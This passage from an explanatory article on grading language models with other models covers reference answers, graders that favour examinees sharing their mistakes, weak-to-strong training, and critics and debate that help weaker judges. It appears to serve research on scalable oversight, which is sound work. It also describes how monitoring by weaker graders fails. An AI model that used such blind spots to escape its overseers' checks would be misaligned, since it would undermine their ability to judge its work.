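| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The correlation is

ρ = (810 × 80 − 90 × 20) / √(900 × 100 × 830 × 170) ≈ 0.56

so ρ² is about 0.31, and 100 human marks are worth 1/0.69 times as many, or about 145. The grader's verdicts are correct 89% of the time, which sounds impressive, but more than half of its rejections are mistakes. When the examinee makes about as few errors as the grader, a rejection is poor evidence of which of them is wrong.

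The best possible grader under these conditions would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the human marks are as useful as 1.8 times as many would be without the grader. This factor gets close to 2 only as the examinee's accuracy approaches 100%.

The fourth condition concerns the grader's verdicts, which can be more accurate than its own answers. If the examinee and the grader would give different wrong answers, the grader correctly rejects the examinee's. A grader that knows slightly less than the examinee may therefore escape the limit on open questions.

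In practice, the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, model grading saved less than half of the human marks except when the leading models of the time graded Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Even GPT-4 saved less than half when it graded the weaker Llama-3-70B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but Llama-3.1-405B still saved less than half when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

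An examiner can do better by choosing which answers people mark. In the example, people could devote 40% of their checks to rejected answers, which make up only 17% of the total, and the examiner could weight the results accordingly. This would raise the factor from 1.45 to about 2.0. Shen and colleagues' method allows some bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Much larger savings require a grader that makes fewer mistakes than the examinee. If the grader makes a quarter as many, the limit on savings with the standard correction rises from 2 to 8. A weak model can be that accurate if it is given the correct answers.

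### Grading with and without a correct answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a grader. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 existing questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 replies. Five of the models then served as graders, and each verdict was the majority of five attempts.

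In one task, the grader saw a correct and an incorrect reply and had to pick the correct one. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human marks beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Grader | Had it answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
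|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, the graders were reliable only on questions they could answer. GPT-4o's agreement (kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference for a question it had got wrong. Taking five votes did not fix this. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement. It helped even more when GPT-4o graded single replies to questions it had got wrong, raising kappa from 0.16 to 0.81.

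With human-written references, the small Qwen2.5-7B graded the same replies better than GPT-4o did without them. A reference makes grading easier because the grader can compare the reply with it instead of working out the answer. For the reply about Tzara's portrait, it only has to match "Robert Delaunay" in the reply to "Robert Delaunay" in the key. Comparing two long calculations is harder, which may be why Qwen still did worse than the larger models when all of them had references.

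The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' average kappa for marking single replies was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so a plausible but wrong reference is worse than none. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in the GPT-4-written references for 15 of the 40 existing questions.

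### Correct answers that differ from the key

A model can grade short factual answers almost as well as a person if it has a good answer key. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the grades from a model given the correct answer matched human judgements on 98% of questions with a single answer and 99.3% of those with several.

Longer answers are harder to grade. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked how well a model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The grader had an official answer to compare with each one, but it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62.1% when people would have given it 72%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

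*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles in many languages, found the same weakness when a riddle had more than one good solution. Individual graders rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of those that people simply labelled correct. Adding a second grader would not have solved this, because the two shared about two thirds of their errors. They also jointly accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

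This matters more when the examinee knows more than the examiner, because the examinee may give a valid answer that nobody put in the key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several graders can't correct the low scores they all give to such answers. The examiner can have people check the rejected answers first and add any valid ones to the key. On the statute questions, checking every rejection would have meant reading 38% of the answers and would have raised GPT-4o's score to 72.9%. The only remaining errors would have been wrongly accepted answers.

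### Graders favour models that make the same mistakes

When there is no key, a grader's errors also depend on whom it is grading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than their accuracy would predict. Their measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

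κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

On each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement for questions with k options is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

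where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The formula assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. If both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, κ_p is 0.107/0.347, or about 0.31. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they agree completely.

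Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, without an answer key. They measured how similar each grader was to each examinee on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The correlation between similarity and the grader's scores averaged 0.84 across the nine graders. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because a capable grader is more similar to other capable models. After the researchers adjusted for the examinees' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

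For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but the obvious explanation is that a grader can't spot a mistake it would have made too.

Using leading models from different companies may not solve this. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure.

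### What a student learns from a weaker supervisor

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced these experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. The student often outperformed the small model, even though some of the labels were wrong.

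Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The table shows the average accuracy on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on true labels | 86.3% |

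The usual explanation, called elicitation, is that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels, even with errors, show it what the task is. Goel and colleagues found support for this. They looked at examples that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly.

They also found signs that the student picks up knowledge from the supervisor. On examples that the supervisor got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Some of this may be luck, because two training runs never produce exactly the same errors. But students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of the two models' mistakes and the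 student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the models.

These results are encouraging for training, but they don't measure what the student knew beforehand, because it may have learned some of the answers from the supervisor during training. A rise in average accuracy also doesn't show which facts the student knows. Most importantly, the researchers could tell that the student had improved on its supervisor only because they had true labels. If they had scored it against the supervisor's labels, a student that copied every mistake would have got 100%, and one that corrected some of them would have scored lower.

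A weak examiner can predict a strong model's results from its past answers, as Qwen3-8B did for much larger models, but this too requires that someone has already graded those answers reliably.

### Help from a critic

When there is no answer key, a second strong model can help a weak grader by looking for mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In one of the two setups they compared, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. In both setups, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

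The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. The judge's solve rate is the share of problems it could solve by itself.

| Strong model | Weaker judge | Judge's solve rate | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
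| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging solutions. This is the best evidence that a weak grader can judge answers it could not have given. In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

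In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an examiner can use questions with known answers to test for both problems before relying on a critic.

Adding a critic is one form of debate, in which strong models argue before a weaker judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested a version of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

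Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Larger panels of models did no better. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in panels of different models.

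Very weak judges may do better when the strong models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered accuracy by about 3% for two stronger groups of judges. These results come from a single pair of strong models.

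These methods all work best when an answer has parts that the grader can check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a grader that doesn't know the answer can still ask how the second step of an argument follows from the first. Even then, a weak grader can object too often. Of the answers that one small model, Flash-Lite, accepted, 97.3% were right, but so were 90.7% of those it did not accept.

A claim about who painted a portrait has no steps to check, so the grader needs outside evidence. This is consistent with earlier debate experiments. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters could draw on a text the judge couldn't see, but gave no consistent advantage when they had no extra information. For factual questions, the examiner should therefore ask the critic for a passage from a reliable source and check that the passage exists. Even a grader with no knowledge of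 Delaunay can read a museum's description of the portrait and see that it names him as the painter.
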